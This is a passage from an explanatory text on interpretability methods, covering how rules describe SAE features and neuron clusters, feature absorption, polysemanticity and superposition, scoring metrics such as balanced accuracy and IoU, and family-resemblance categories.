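| Refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Refinement clearly helped only on AG News. Across all datasets and settings, its advantage over the first description had a p-value of 0.09, so chance could explain it. The evidence for refinement is stronger in the error rates inside the problem groups. On the COVID tweets, the median error rate in these groups fell from 73% to 28% with examples written from the refined description. It fell to 31% with examples written without a description and only to 41% with the first description, so an imprecise description was worse than none on this dataset.

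One AG News group contained reports on a court striking down a law about blocking websites, a regulator's powers over internet telephony, and opposition to city broadband networks. The first description already named both conditions, legal or regulatory matters and the internet or technology sector. The refined one mainly added that the issues "are debated". When Menon and Srivastava replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the explainer, refinement raised accuracy on AG News only from 86.4% to 86.9% and lowered it on TREC from 81.1% to 79.6%. A stronger explainer may find the conditions on its first attempt, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

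They also ran a study in which 24 people decided whether new texts belonged to an error group. The non-members were hard negatives, chosen because they resembled at least one text in the group. People who read a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw example texts. This shows that a sentence can convey a group better than examples do. It doesn't show that refinement made the difference, because nobody saw the first descriptions.

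Later systems apply the loop to a model's internals. *SAGE* develops several explanations of an SAE feature in parallel and tests them on the SAE, partly to handle polysemantic features.

### Overlaps and remainders

If two features each have a meaning, a rule might also describe the inputs that activate both, or those that activate the first but not the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five times as often as expected by chance. A rule described the inputs that activate both features with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For inputs that activate the first but not the second, the share was between 1% and 4%.

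One successful overlap was between a feature for names from the ancient world, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and a feature for words meaning "old", such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both fired on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". A language model classed 14 of the 37 well-described overlaps as plain conjunctions like this one. In 7 others, it found nothing in common between the two features, yet the overlap had a clear meaning of its own.

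Single features did no better than this 31%. Only 26% of randomly chosen features had a rule with a balanced accuracy of at least 75%, although this is a different measure. The rules for the remainders performed at chance, and they accepted the shared tokens more often than the tokens they were meant to describe. Zhang and colleagues explain that the overlap usually contains the most typical tokens of both features, which leaves the marginal ones for the remainder. A rule of the form "A but not B" is as short as "A and B", but it helps only if the proposer can say what A and B are.

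### Feature absorption

An SAE feature can also have exceptions that its apparent meaning does not suggest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score for detecting words that start with S was 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) recognized its first letter.

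A second feature, specific to the word "short", fired instead. Its output vector had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine similarity with the probe's direction for S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching this feature off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the S direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The feature for "short" carried the information that the word starts with S in place of the main feature, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

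*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example from geography. Everything about India is also about Asia, so an SAE may learn one feature for India and another for Asia except India.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Training an SAE penalises activity, and absorption lets one feature do the work of two. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation vector is f₁ for other words with S and f₁ + f₂ for "short". Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with these weights, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption:

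- feature 1 reads the direction f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁;
- feature 2 reads the direction f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

A feature's activation is the dot product of the input with the direction it reads, or zero if that is negative.

| Input | Activation of feature 1 | Activation of feature 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (another S word) | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |

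The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the penalty on activity matters. If p₁₁ is the probability of "short" and p₁₀ that of any other S word, the expected activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

It falls as δ rises, so full absorption is cheapest. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

The calculation shows that absorption lowers the loss within this family of weights, but not that training will produce it. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these probabilities and two further, independent features. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When the second could occur only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the second could also occur alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the first feature still fired on the shared inputs but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.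 The activation threshold for membership then determines whether such an input counts as an exception.

The same mechanism works for many words at once. Feature 1 can read f₁ minus the directions of "short", "snake" and any other word with its own feature. Each subtraction lowers the expected activity further, which benefits the SAE, but it also adds an exception that makes an English rule longer.

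### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs, which have more features, and in sparser ones, where fewer features fire at once. They counted a word as absorbed only if the main features did not fire at all, the probe still detected the letter, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This definition excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features together, so they regard their rates as underestimates.

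*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, measures each feature's contribution to the probe direction instead of switching features off. Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of criterion to first letters and found the highest absorption rates in Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K strongest features for each input. With about 65,000 features and K between 20 and 40, other features had absorbed 22% to 32% of the tokens whose letter the probe recognized. With K of at least 160, the rate was at most 2.4%. In ReLU SAEs, which limit active features with a penalty instead of a fixed number, it was at most 7.8%. But some of the sparsest ReLU SAEs had no feature that represented the letter properly, so their low rates do not mean that "starts with S" describes a feature well.

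Less sparsity removes the need to list exceptions in a rule, but it also makes the features less specific. At K = 640 there was almost no absorption, but the main feature for a letter fired on at least half the tokens starting with each of 8.9 different letters, on average. A rule like "starts with S" does not describe such a feature.

Nested training is another way to reduce absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input with only its first few features, then with progressively larger sets, which encourages the early features to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this training substantially reduces absorption on Gemma-2-2B but does not guarantee that the same features appear in every training run. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, uses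 nested training.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which an SAE keeps only a general feature, such as fruit, and drops those for apple and banana. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, each with an individual part of size α, and the sparsity penalty is λ per active feature. The k specific features add λk to the loss. The general feature adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With only one fruit present, the general feature alone never gives a lower loss. The rule "is a fruit" would cover a cluster formed this way without exceptions.

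### When a list of exceptions stops being a rule

Some exceptions have a short description. In one Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the main feature for tokens starting with S missed 682 test tokens. Another feature, which responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, had absorbed 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". The rule "starts with S but not with St" would exclude these, though it would also wrongly exclude any St tokens on which the main feature does fire.

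In the SAEs with about 65,000 features, the exceptions were much more scattered. At K = 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing features, and it took 26 of them to account for half the absorbed tokens. Most of these features were for a particular word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". About half the tokens that activate an absorbing feature do not begin with the letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, and that the absorbing concept can be a special case of the general one, as "short" is of "starts with S", but need not be.

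Such a list can be too long to fit in a sentence. Suppose that 5,000 words start with S and a feature is silent on 5% of them, the share that *SAEBench* uses as an illustration. There are about 2¹⁴²⁷ ways to choose these 250 words but only 2³¹² strings of 20 words, so almost none of the possible lists can be described exactly in 20 words. Adding the list to the rule would also barely raise its score. If S words make up 10% of the vocabulary, the silent ones are only about 0.55% of the non-members, and plain "starts with S" already has a balanced accuracy of 99.7%. If the contrast set contained only the silent S words, the same plain rule would score 50%.

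A rule with a long exception clause can still be a rule if the clause applies to words that nobody has checked. One can test this by writing the clause from half the known exceptions and applying it to the other half. A clause such as "words that start with St" can pass. If there are 250 known exceptions, a list of 125 of them will catch none of the other 125. Such a list predicts nothing, so it is not a rule, even if it fits every word on which it was based.

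Some gaps are neither arbitrary nor due to absorption. Across the SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, other features had absorbed only 19% of the tokens that a first-letter feature missed. Many of the rest were non-English words whose first letter the model itself encodes weakly, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". A proposer given enough of these examples could describe the exception in a phrase.

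The rule "starts with S, unless a more specific SAE feature activates instead" also accounts for the absorbed words, but a judge who sees only the text cannot apply it. The exceptions depend on the SAE's width and sparsity, so they are weak evidence of how the language model represents first letters. In Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe correctly identifies the first letter of 95.8% of test tokens. If a researcher formed the cluster from the probe's answers instead of one feature's activations, "starts with S" would fit it closely without a list of exceptions.

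## Disjunctions: unrelated groups or one abstract category

A cluster of texts about dogs and texts about tax law can be described briefly, but only with an OR. If the rule language allows only one subject per rule, the procedure can only produce a rule that covers half the cluster, or a vaguer one that covers all of it and much else. Other clusters look just as mixed, but their texts share a property that nobody thought to name. A rule of the form "A or B" describes both kinds of cluster, so a researcher needs further evidence to tell them apart.

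### Where mixed clusters come from

Polysemantic neurons are the best-known source of mixed clusters. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a clear case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to a combination of input properties that are generated independently of each other. In real text, whether two subjects are unrelated is often a matter of judgment.

Researchers often attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, where a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. When the properties were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each property was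 absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four, arranged in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose the two dimensions are neurons that output zero instead of any negative value, and the first neuron lies along the direction for dogs. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so this neuron outputs 1 for dogs, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each of the two neighbours, and 0 for the other two. If the neighbours are tax law and chess, a researcher who counts every input that activates the neuron gets a cluster of all three subjects, but only dogs remain if the threshold is raised to 0.5.

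The overlap causes few problems as long as the properties are rare. If each is present on 10% of inputs and they occur independently, any two occur together on only 1%. The next step of the computation can filter out a response as weak as 0.31. Larger networks can represent far more properties this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

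A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only dogs and tax law, in directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons. The first neuron then outputs about 0.71 for either subject, although the layer has a dimension for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of rotation and adds that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity. According to this survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. SAE features can also be polysemantic, which *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes partly to events that occur together in the training data.

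With both rotation and superposition, a single neuron mixes unrelated subjects, but the network may still represent each subject separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports single neurons in the early layers of language models that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. The summed activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. A rule for any one of the three neurons would need several ORs, but a rule for their sum would only need to name the compound.

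### The ceiling for a rule that names one part

Suppose that a cluster consists of K unrelated parts of equal size and that a rule matches one of them exactly. The rule accepts 1/K of the members and rejects every non-member, so

balanced accuracy = (1/K + 1) / 2 = (1 + 1/K) / 2.

"Is about dogs" therefore scores 75% on the cluster of dogs and tax law, and no rule about dogs alone can score higher. With five parts, the maximum is 60%. If the parts differ in size, the share of the named part replaces 1/K. In a cluster that is 90% dogs and 10% tax law, "is about dogs" scores 95%, so a researcher could easily miss the second subject.

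An umbrella rule is true of all the parts. It accepts every member, as "is legal text" does on the cluster of French legal texts, so if it also accepts a share q of the non-members, its balanced accuracy is again 1 − q/2. This is higher than (1 + 1/K)/2 whenever q is below 1 − 1/K.

| Number of equal parts | Score of a rule that names one part exactly | An umbrella rule wins if it accepts less than this share of non-members |
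|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 55% | 90% |

Suppose a generous judge finds "concerns running a household" true of every text about dogs or tax law, and of 40% of all other texts. The rule scores 80%, compared with 75% for "is about dogs", although a reader would not guess either subject from it. If the cluster has five unrelated parts, a rule that accepts every member and three quarters of all non-members still scores 62.5%, compared with 60% for a rule that names one part.

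The reader would notice the difference when using the rule to find members. If 100 of 100,000 texts belong to the cluster, "is about dogs" matches 50 texts, all of them members, while "concerns running a household" matches all 100 members and 39,960 other texts.

### Scores that favour vague labels

Other scores rank these rules differently. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are in the cluster and fit the rule, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. A rule that exactly describes one of K equal parts has an IoU of 1/K. An umbrella rule scores higher only if it wrongly includes fewer than K − 1 non-members for every member. For a cluster of 100 members in two parts, that means fewer than 100 wrong texts, however large the collection is. "Concerns running a household" has an IoU of 0.0025, compared with 0.5 for "is about dogs".

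*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses a small example with a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives the scores of three labels on these six images, and their scores after adding 97 pictures of vehicles to the non-members. The vehicles are not in the paper's example and are added here for illustration.

| Label | Balanced accuracy, 6 images | Balanced accuracy, 103 images | IoU, both sets |
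|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 83% | 83% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 50% | 98.5% | 0.50 |

Including the vehicles raises the score of the rule "animal" from chance to almost perfect, but the rule is no more informative about the neuron. Its IoU doesn't change, because IoU doesn't count inputs that are neither in the cluster nor covered by the rule.

The same study tested this bias on real neurons. It took the correct label for each neuron and doubled the set of inputs it covered by adding random ones. IoU and F1 fell by more than 0.001 for over 99% of the neurons, but balanced accuracy fell that much for only 54%, because it changes little when few inputs belong to the cluster. If a share p of all inputs belongs to the cluster, the doubled label wrongly includes p/(1 − p) of the non-members, which lowers balanced accuracy by p/(2(1 − p)). This drop is smaller than 0.001 for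 any p below about 0.2%, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever p is.

Published labels tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned the labels of SAE features into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their feature almost perfectly, and the rest matched too much text, to varying degrees. *FADE* (2025) found SAE labels so broad that it was hard to use them to write texts that reliably activate the feature.

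Having a language model write new texts from a label can show that the label is too broad. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) distinguishes this kind of test from one in which the model uses the label to recognize known examples. Broad labels do badly on the first kind because many of the new texts don't activate the feature. On the second kind, which includes balanced accuracy, a slightly broad label can score as well as the right one.

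Scores can also conflict on a single feature. In an example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the proposer labeled a feature "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" from one sample of activating texts. From another sample, it wrote a label about formal or technical documents that included both scientific abstracts and legal material. The detection scores, which come from yes-or-no judgments, were nearly equal at 0.60 and 0.65. The narrow label scored higher on purity, at 0.78 against 0.25, while the broad label scored higher on simulation, at 0.40 against −0.32. A researcher who reports only one of these scores is therefore in effect choosing how vague the labels will be.

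Hard negatives reduce the bias here too. If texts about cooking, cleaning and furniture make up half of the contrast set, neither "concerns running a household" nor "is about dogs" scores above 75%, so the researcher can at least tell that something is missing.

### Mu and Andreas's search for formulas

A more direct remedy is to allow OR in the rule language, as Mu and Andreas (2020) did for a vision model and a language model in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their experiment began the research on whether the parts of such a rule belong together.

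The vision model was ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, each of which has a separate activation for every region of an image. They tested the neurons on images in which people had labelled 1,105 concepts pixel by pixel, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, they selected the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activations and looked for the formula whose pixels had the highest IoU with that set.

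Nobody can try every formula, so they used beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Beam search is fast but can miss the best formula, because a concept that is useful only in combination with others may drop out early.

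With a maximum formula length of one, the method is the same as Network Dissection, and the mean IoU was 0.059. Raising the maximum to ten increased the mean IoU to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. For neuron 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included pitches, courts and baseball grounds but excluded football fields and railings, had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, with the odd exception of football fields.

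Even after the 68% increase, the IoU is only 0.099, so the formula and the neuron share about a tenth of their combined pixels. The low IoU is partly due to the threshold. If a concept covers 2% of all pixels and the neuron is active on 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if the neuron fires only on that concept. Mu and Andreas also mention noisy activations and concepts missing from the list. Part of the increase was to be expected because the search can choose among many more formulas. There are about 1.3 billion ordered choices of three concepts, before counting the connectives.

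Only 42% of the single labels that the method found belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97% of the three-concept formulas. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that neurons are more specialized than single labels suggest. Some of the increase could also come from the larger number of possible formulas, since small differences in the data can give two similar neurons different formulas.

They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 fell into three kinds.

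| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts have obviously related meanings | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| The concepts share something visible, though their meanings are not obviously related | 28 | Cradle or bus or fire escape |
| One concept minus another | 10 | Water or river, but not blue |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes share vertical rails, and Mu and Andreas concluded that this neuron detects them. The list of 1,105 concepts had no entry for vertical rails, so the search could only return objects that have them. With that entry, a formula of length one might have replaced the formula of length three. A language model that writes its own labels could have suggested "vertical rails" if it identified what the pictures have in common.

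One of the polysemantic neurons fired on clean rooms and also on ice and igloos. Its formula has the same form as the one for rails. Someone told the two apart by looking at the images and seeing a common property in the rails case but not in this one.

### When a good fit is a bad sign

The study's language model classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Mu and Andreas built formulas for neurons near its output from simple facts about the two sentences, such as whether a particular word or part of speech occurs in one of them, or how many words they share. They also added an operator that replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning. This lets a formula cover a group of words related to "couch" with a single term, where plain English would need a list. The scores kept rising as formulas grew past length 30, whereas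 in the vision model they rose only until about length ten.

Many of the formulas exposed shortcuts. Neuron 15 fired when the second sentence contained "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits", unless "sits" also occurred in the first. Others fired when the sentences shared most of their words, or when "man" occurred in the first sentence but not the second.

Mu and Andreas compared how well a formula fits a neuron with how often the model is right while that neuron is active. The correlation was 0.31 in the vision model, which was somewhat more accurate when well-described neurons were active, and −0.60 in the language model, which was less accurate. They attribute the reversal to the concepts available for the formulas. The vision concepts are objects and places that help identify a scene, but the language concepts are too simple for the task, so a neuron that fits one of them closely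 is probably relying on a coincidental pattern in the training data. A high score therefore shows only that the concept list contains what the model has learned, which may not be sensible.

### Predicting new members

Calling a neuron labeled "cradle or bus or fire escape" a vertical-rails detector makes a prediction about images that nobody has checked yet. If the neuron detects rails, it should fire on picket fences and banisters, which are not in the formula, but not on a cradle with solid sides. If it responds to three unrelated objects, it should do the reverse.

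The held-out test for exception clauses also works here, and it does not require a proposed property. The researcher hides one part of the cluster, lets the proposer write a rule from the other parts, and tests the rule on the hidden part. For neuron 106, a proposer that saw only tennis, volleyball and badminton courts might write "sports grounds", which would cover the hidden baseball fields. For the cluster of dog and tax-law texts, a precise rule written from the tax-law texts would accept none of the dog texts, so its balanced accuracy on them would be 50%.

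A rule can pass this test just by being vague. "Concerns running a household" would accept the hidden dog texts, and it would score 80% even if it also accepted 40% of the non-members. The test therefore needs hard negatives. Football fields are one for the category "sports grounds", since neuron 106 does not fire on them. A defender of the category has to explain that exception or accept that "sports grounds" is only an approximation.

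Success on one new kind of object is also weak evidence. If the neuron fires on picket fences, they may be a fourth unrelated kind of object that it responds to. This would be much less likely if the neuron fired on several new kinds of object that have little in common apart from rails. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the proposer may have missed a shared property.

People's judgments of what belongs together are not a reliable substitute for the test. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, one annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets. The figure of 69% for meaningful neurons depends on the same kind of judgment. A useful control would be to mix in formulas made of randomly drawn concepts and measure how often raters find a common property in them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses a measurement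 instead of a rater. It generates several descriptions of each feature and counts the feature as more polysemantic the less similar they are. But descriptions of cradles, buses and fire escapes would also look dissimilar, even if all three belonged to one abstract category.

### A shared word instead of a shared subject

Sometimes the parts of a disjunction are unrelated in meaning but share a word. A neuron that fires on texts about lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". A proposer that looks for topics will write "finance or rivers", although the single rule "contains the word 'bank'" fits both parts.

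Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined how common this is, using 407 English words with at least two distinct meanings. They compared the neurons active on pairs of sentences that shared either a word used with different meanings or a meaning expressed by different words. In all nine models tested, the neurons overlapped more for a shared word than for a shared meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

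In SAEs, too, between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that such features don't show that the model has packed two unrelated concepts into one unit.

Their most striking example doesn't fully support this reading. One GPT-2 feature responded about equally to the different meanings of each of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. But the 232 words share no single form, and a feature active on nearly half of all inputs could be responding to something much more general, such as a word's position or grammatical role. In either case, its public label, about adjectives and adverbs that describe sound or scale, is probably wrong.

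When the parts of a cluster share one word, such as "bank", a researcher can easily test whether the neuron depends on it by replacing it with "lender" in the financial texts and "shore" in the river texts. If the neuron stops firing, the word was the common property, but if it keeps firing, the neuron is responding to the meanings.

### Comparing the effects of the parts

Two parts might also belong together because the model does the same thing with both. A researcher can test this by switching off the neuron on texts about dogs and on texts about tax law, and comparing how the model's output changes.

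A single neuron with activation a adds a·w to the next layer, where w is its list of outgoing weights. Since w doesn't depend on what made the neuron fire, equally strong activations from dogs and from tax law have the same direct effect. Any difference must come from other neurons active at the same time. The test is therefore more informative for clusters of whole activation vectors, whose members can differ in what they pass to the next layer.

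Mu and Andreas's clean-room neuron shows that a shared effect on a model's answer is weak evidence of a shared category. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the model's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", but few people would call igloos and clean rooms one category. Other networks trained on the same data didn't make this mistake, so Mu and Andreas regard it as a quirk of the one model. But when they turned the water in a swimming hole blue, many models answered "grotto", which suggests that the link between non-blue water and swimming holes comes from the data.

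Ait Hou and Hwa studied words with two meanings, A and B. They replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their average values and compared the resulting changes in perplexity for the two meanings. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change on texts with meaning A | Change on texts with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Those that distinguish A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
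| Those that distinguish B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Those that respond to both alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Switching off neurons that distinguish one meaning affected mainly that meaning. Switching off neurons that respond to both meanings alike had similar effects on A and B, but only because both effects were close to zero. Switching off random neurons produced larger changes. A researcher should therefore check that switching off a neuron has some effect before treating similar effects on A and B as evidence for one category.

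A shared effect can also define a category that isn't visible in the inputs. Neuron 15 groups the verbs "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" because sentences containing them were often labelled "contradiction" in the training data, and the neuron pushes the model towards that answer. Other verbs with the same association might activate the neuron too, so the property could predict new members. But the usual procedure can't use this property as a rule, because a judge who reads only the two sentences can't check whether a verb was associated with contradictions in a set of 570,000 sentence pairs.

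### Changing the dataset

The song questions, dated events and pocket scenes that activated BERT's neuron 221 in different text collections could be parts of a disjunction or artifacts of the collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose telling such cases apart by distinguishing three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a given direction from any point in activation space. A dataset-level concept does so only among texts from one collection. A local concept forms a cluster of similar sentences but has no direction.

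To look for global concepts, they sorted the sentences of each collection by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend. In single collections, 23% to 30% did, but only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.06%, so some global directions exist. But most patterns that a researcher would find in one collection are absent from at least one of the others.

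A theme that disappears in a new collection is therefore suspect as a description of what the neuron responds to, but the neuron may still respond to one property rather than a list of unrelated things. Suppose one set of photographs shows nurseries and another shows streets. The strongest examples for a neuron that responds to vertical rails would be cradles in the first set and buses and fire escapes in the second. The themes change completely even though the property stays the same, so the researcher has to test the proposed property in each collection instead of comparing the themes.

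A theme that persists across collections isn't conclusive either, because a neuron for dogs and tax law would show both subjects in any collection that contains them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the BERT problem by drawing its examples from at least two parts of a large, varied collection. It acknowledges that the problem could return if a neuron's highest activations all occur in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose without program code.

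### Giving the model more room

Superposition suggests one more test. If a network combined dogs and tax law only because it ran out of dimensions, a larger network should separate them. Elhage and colleagues use this idea in their working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. By this definition, "cat" and "car" are features, and "cat plus car" is a mixture. The definition also allows properties that people don't yet understand, which a definition based on human concepts would exclude.

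A researcher can train a wider SAE on the same activations and see whether the cluster splits. Ait Hou and Hwa compared GPT-2 SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The share of features that responded alike to both meanings of a word was nearly the same in both SAEs. If the smaller SAE had merged the meanings only because it had too few features, the share would probably have been lower in the larger one. The result fits their view that many of these features respond to the word itself.

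A split is weaker evidence, because wider SAEs also break up real categories. The feature for "starts with S" failed to activate on "short" because a more specific feature had absorbed it, even though one rule covers "short" and the other S words. If a wider SAE divided the vertical-rails neuron's images into cradles, buses and fire escapes, the researcher would still have to check whether picket fences activate any of the new features.

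## Many weak cues: family resemblance and writing style

Some clusters have neither a common property nor separate parts that a list could name. Suppose that a model groups texts that sound friendly. Some of them have exclamation marks and contractions, some have jokes and questions to the reader, and others mix these in different ways. No cue occurs in all of them, and a stern letter may contain one or two, so no cue is necessary or sufficient. The model can still sort the texts reliably by adding up the cues. If cᵢ is 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, a text belongs to the cluster when

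w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ ≥ θ,

where the weight wᵢ is the strength of cue i and θ is a threshold. AND and OR are special cases. With two cues of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives "A and B", and a threshold of 1 gives "A or B". With more cues and a threshold in between, the cluster is much harder to put into words.

### Family resemblance and prototypes

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described groups like this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using games as his example. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it does not win anything. Some need skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait of people in one family. He called this pattern family resemblance. Goodman's three two-coloured bars are a small example, since any two of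 them share a colour but no colour appears on all three.

In 1975, the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found the same pattern in everyday categories. They asked students to list the attributes of twenty members of each of several categories, such as furniture, vehicles and fruit. Hardly any attribute applied to all twenty members. The members that shared the most attributes with the rest were also the ones people rated as the best examples. A chair, for instance, is a more typical piece of furniture than a telephone. On this view, membership depends on how close something is to a prototype, a typical or average member, and can come in degrees.

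Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave the idea a geometric form by treating a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or sweetness. He proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions, which means that anything between two members is also a member. If each thing belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype, the regions are convex. K-means assigns inputs to centres in the same way, so every k-means cluster is convex, including those that nobody can name. But Gärdenfors's dimensions are qualities that people perceive or think with, and a model's activations need not correspond to any of those.

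A short rule can describe a family-resemblance category. People can't define "game", but they can apply the word, so "is about a game" is a good predicate for the judge. A short rule is harder to write when a cluster has this kind of structure and English has no word for it.

### A majority of nine cues

Ordinary rules can do badly without such a word. For example, suppose nine cues each occur in half of all texts, independently of each other, and a text belongs to the cluster if it has at least five of them. Half of all texts then belong to the cluster, so plain and balanced accuracy are the same.

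The best rule that mentions one cue is "has cue A". Cue A decides whether a text belongs only when exactly four of the other eight cues are present, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or 27.3%. In those cases the rule is always right. In the rest, it is right half the time, so

accuracy = 0.273 + 0.727 / 2 = 63.7%.

Adding a second cue with AND or OR leaves the score at 63.7%, because a text with exactly one of the two cues is as likely to belong as not. Rules that count cues do better, but the score rises only gradually as more cues are counted.

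| Rule | Agreement with membership |
|---|---|
| One cue | 63.7% |
| Two cues joined by AND or OR | 63.7% |
| At least two of three cues | 71.5% |
| At least three of five cues | 78.5% |
| At least four of seven cues | 86.3% |
| At least five of all nine cues | 100% |

To describe the cluster exactly as an OR of ANDs, a rule has to list all 126 ways of choosing five cues from nine. Each AND names five cues, which makes 630 literals. Every AND is needed, because a text with only its five cues satisfies none of the others. A single AND, such as "has A, B, C, D and E", covers one sixteenth of the members and scores 53.1%. Nesting the ANDs and ORs can shorten the formula, as it did for the three-cue version of this problem, type IV in the experiments of Shepard and colleagues.

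A single English rule can combine many weak cues by using the word "most". "Has most of these nine features", followed by the list, is one sentence, and a judge who can recognize each feature can apply it. Finding the nine features in the first place is harder.

Suppose a proposer reads 30 members and 30 non-members, the numbers Zhang and colleagues used for tokens. A real cue will occur in about 19 of the members and 11 of the non-members, a lead of eight. But if the texts also have 1,000 traits that are unrelated to membership, and each occurs in half of all texts, about 26 of those traits will have a lead of at least eight by chance. The nine real cues would be hard to pick out, even for a proposer that noticed every trait and counted correctly. With 300 texts on each side, a real cue leads by about 82, and a lead that large almost never occurs by chance. Finding weak cues therefore requires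 counting across hundreds of texts, but most proposers read a few dozen at most and look for a common theme.

### When the cues have a common cause

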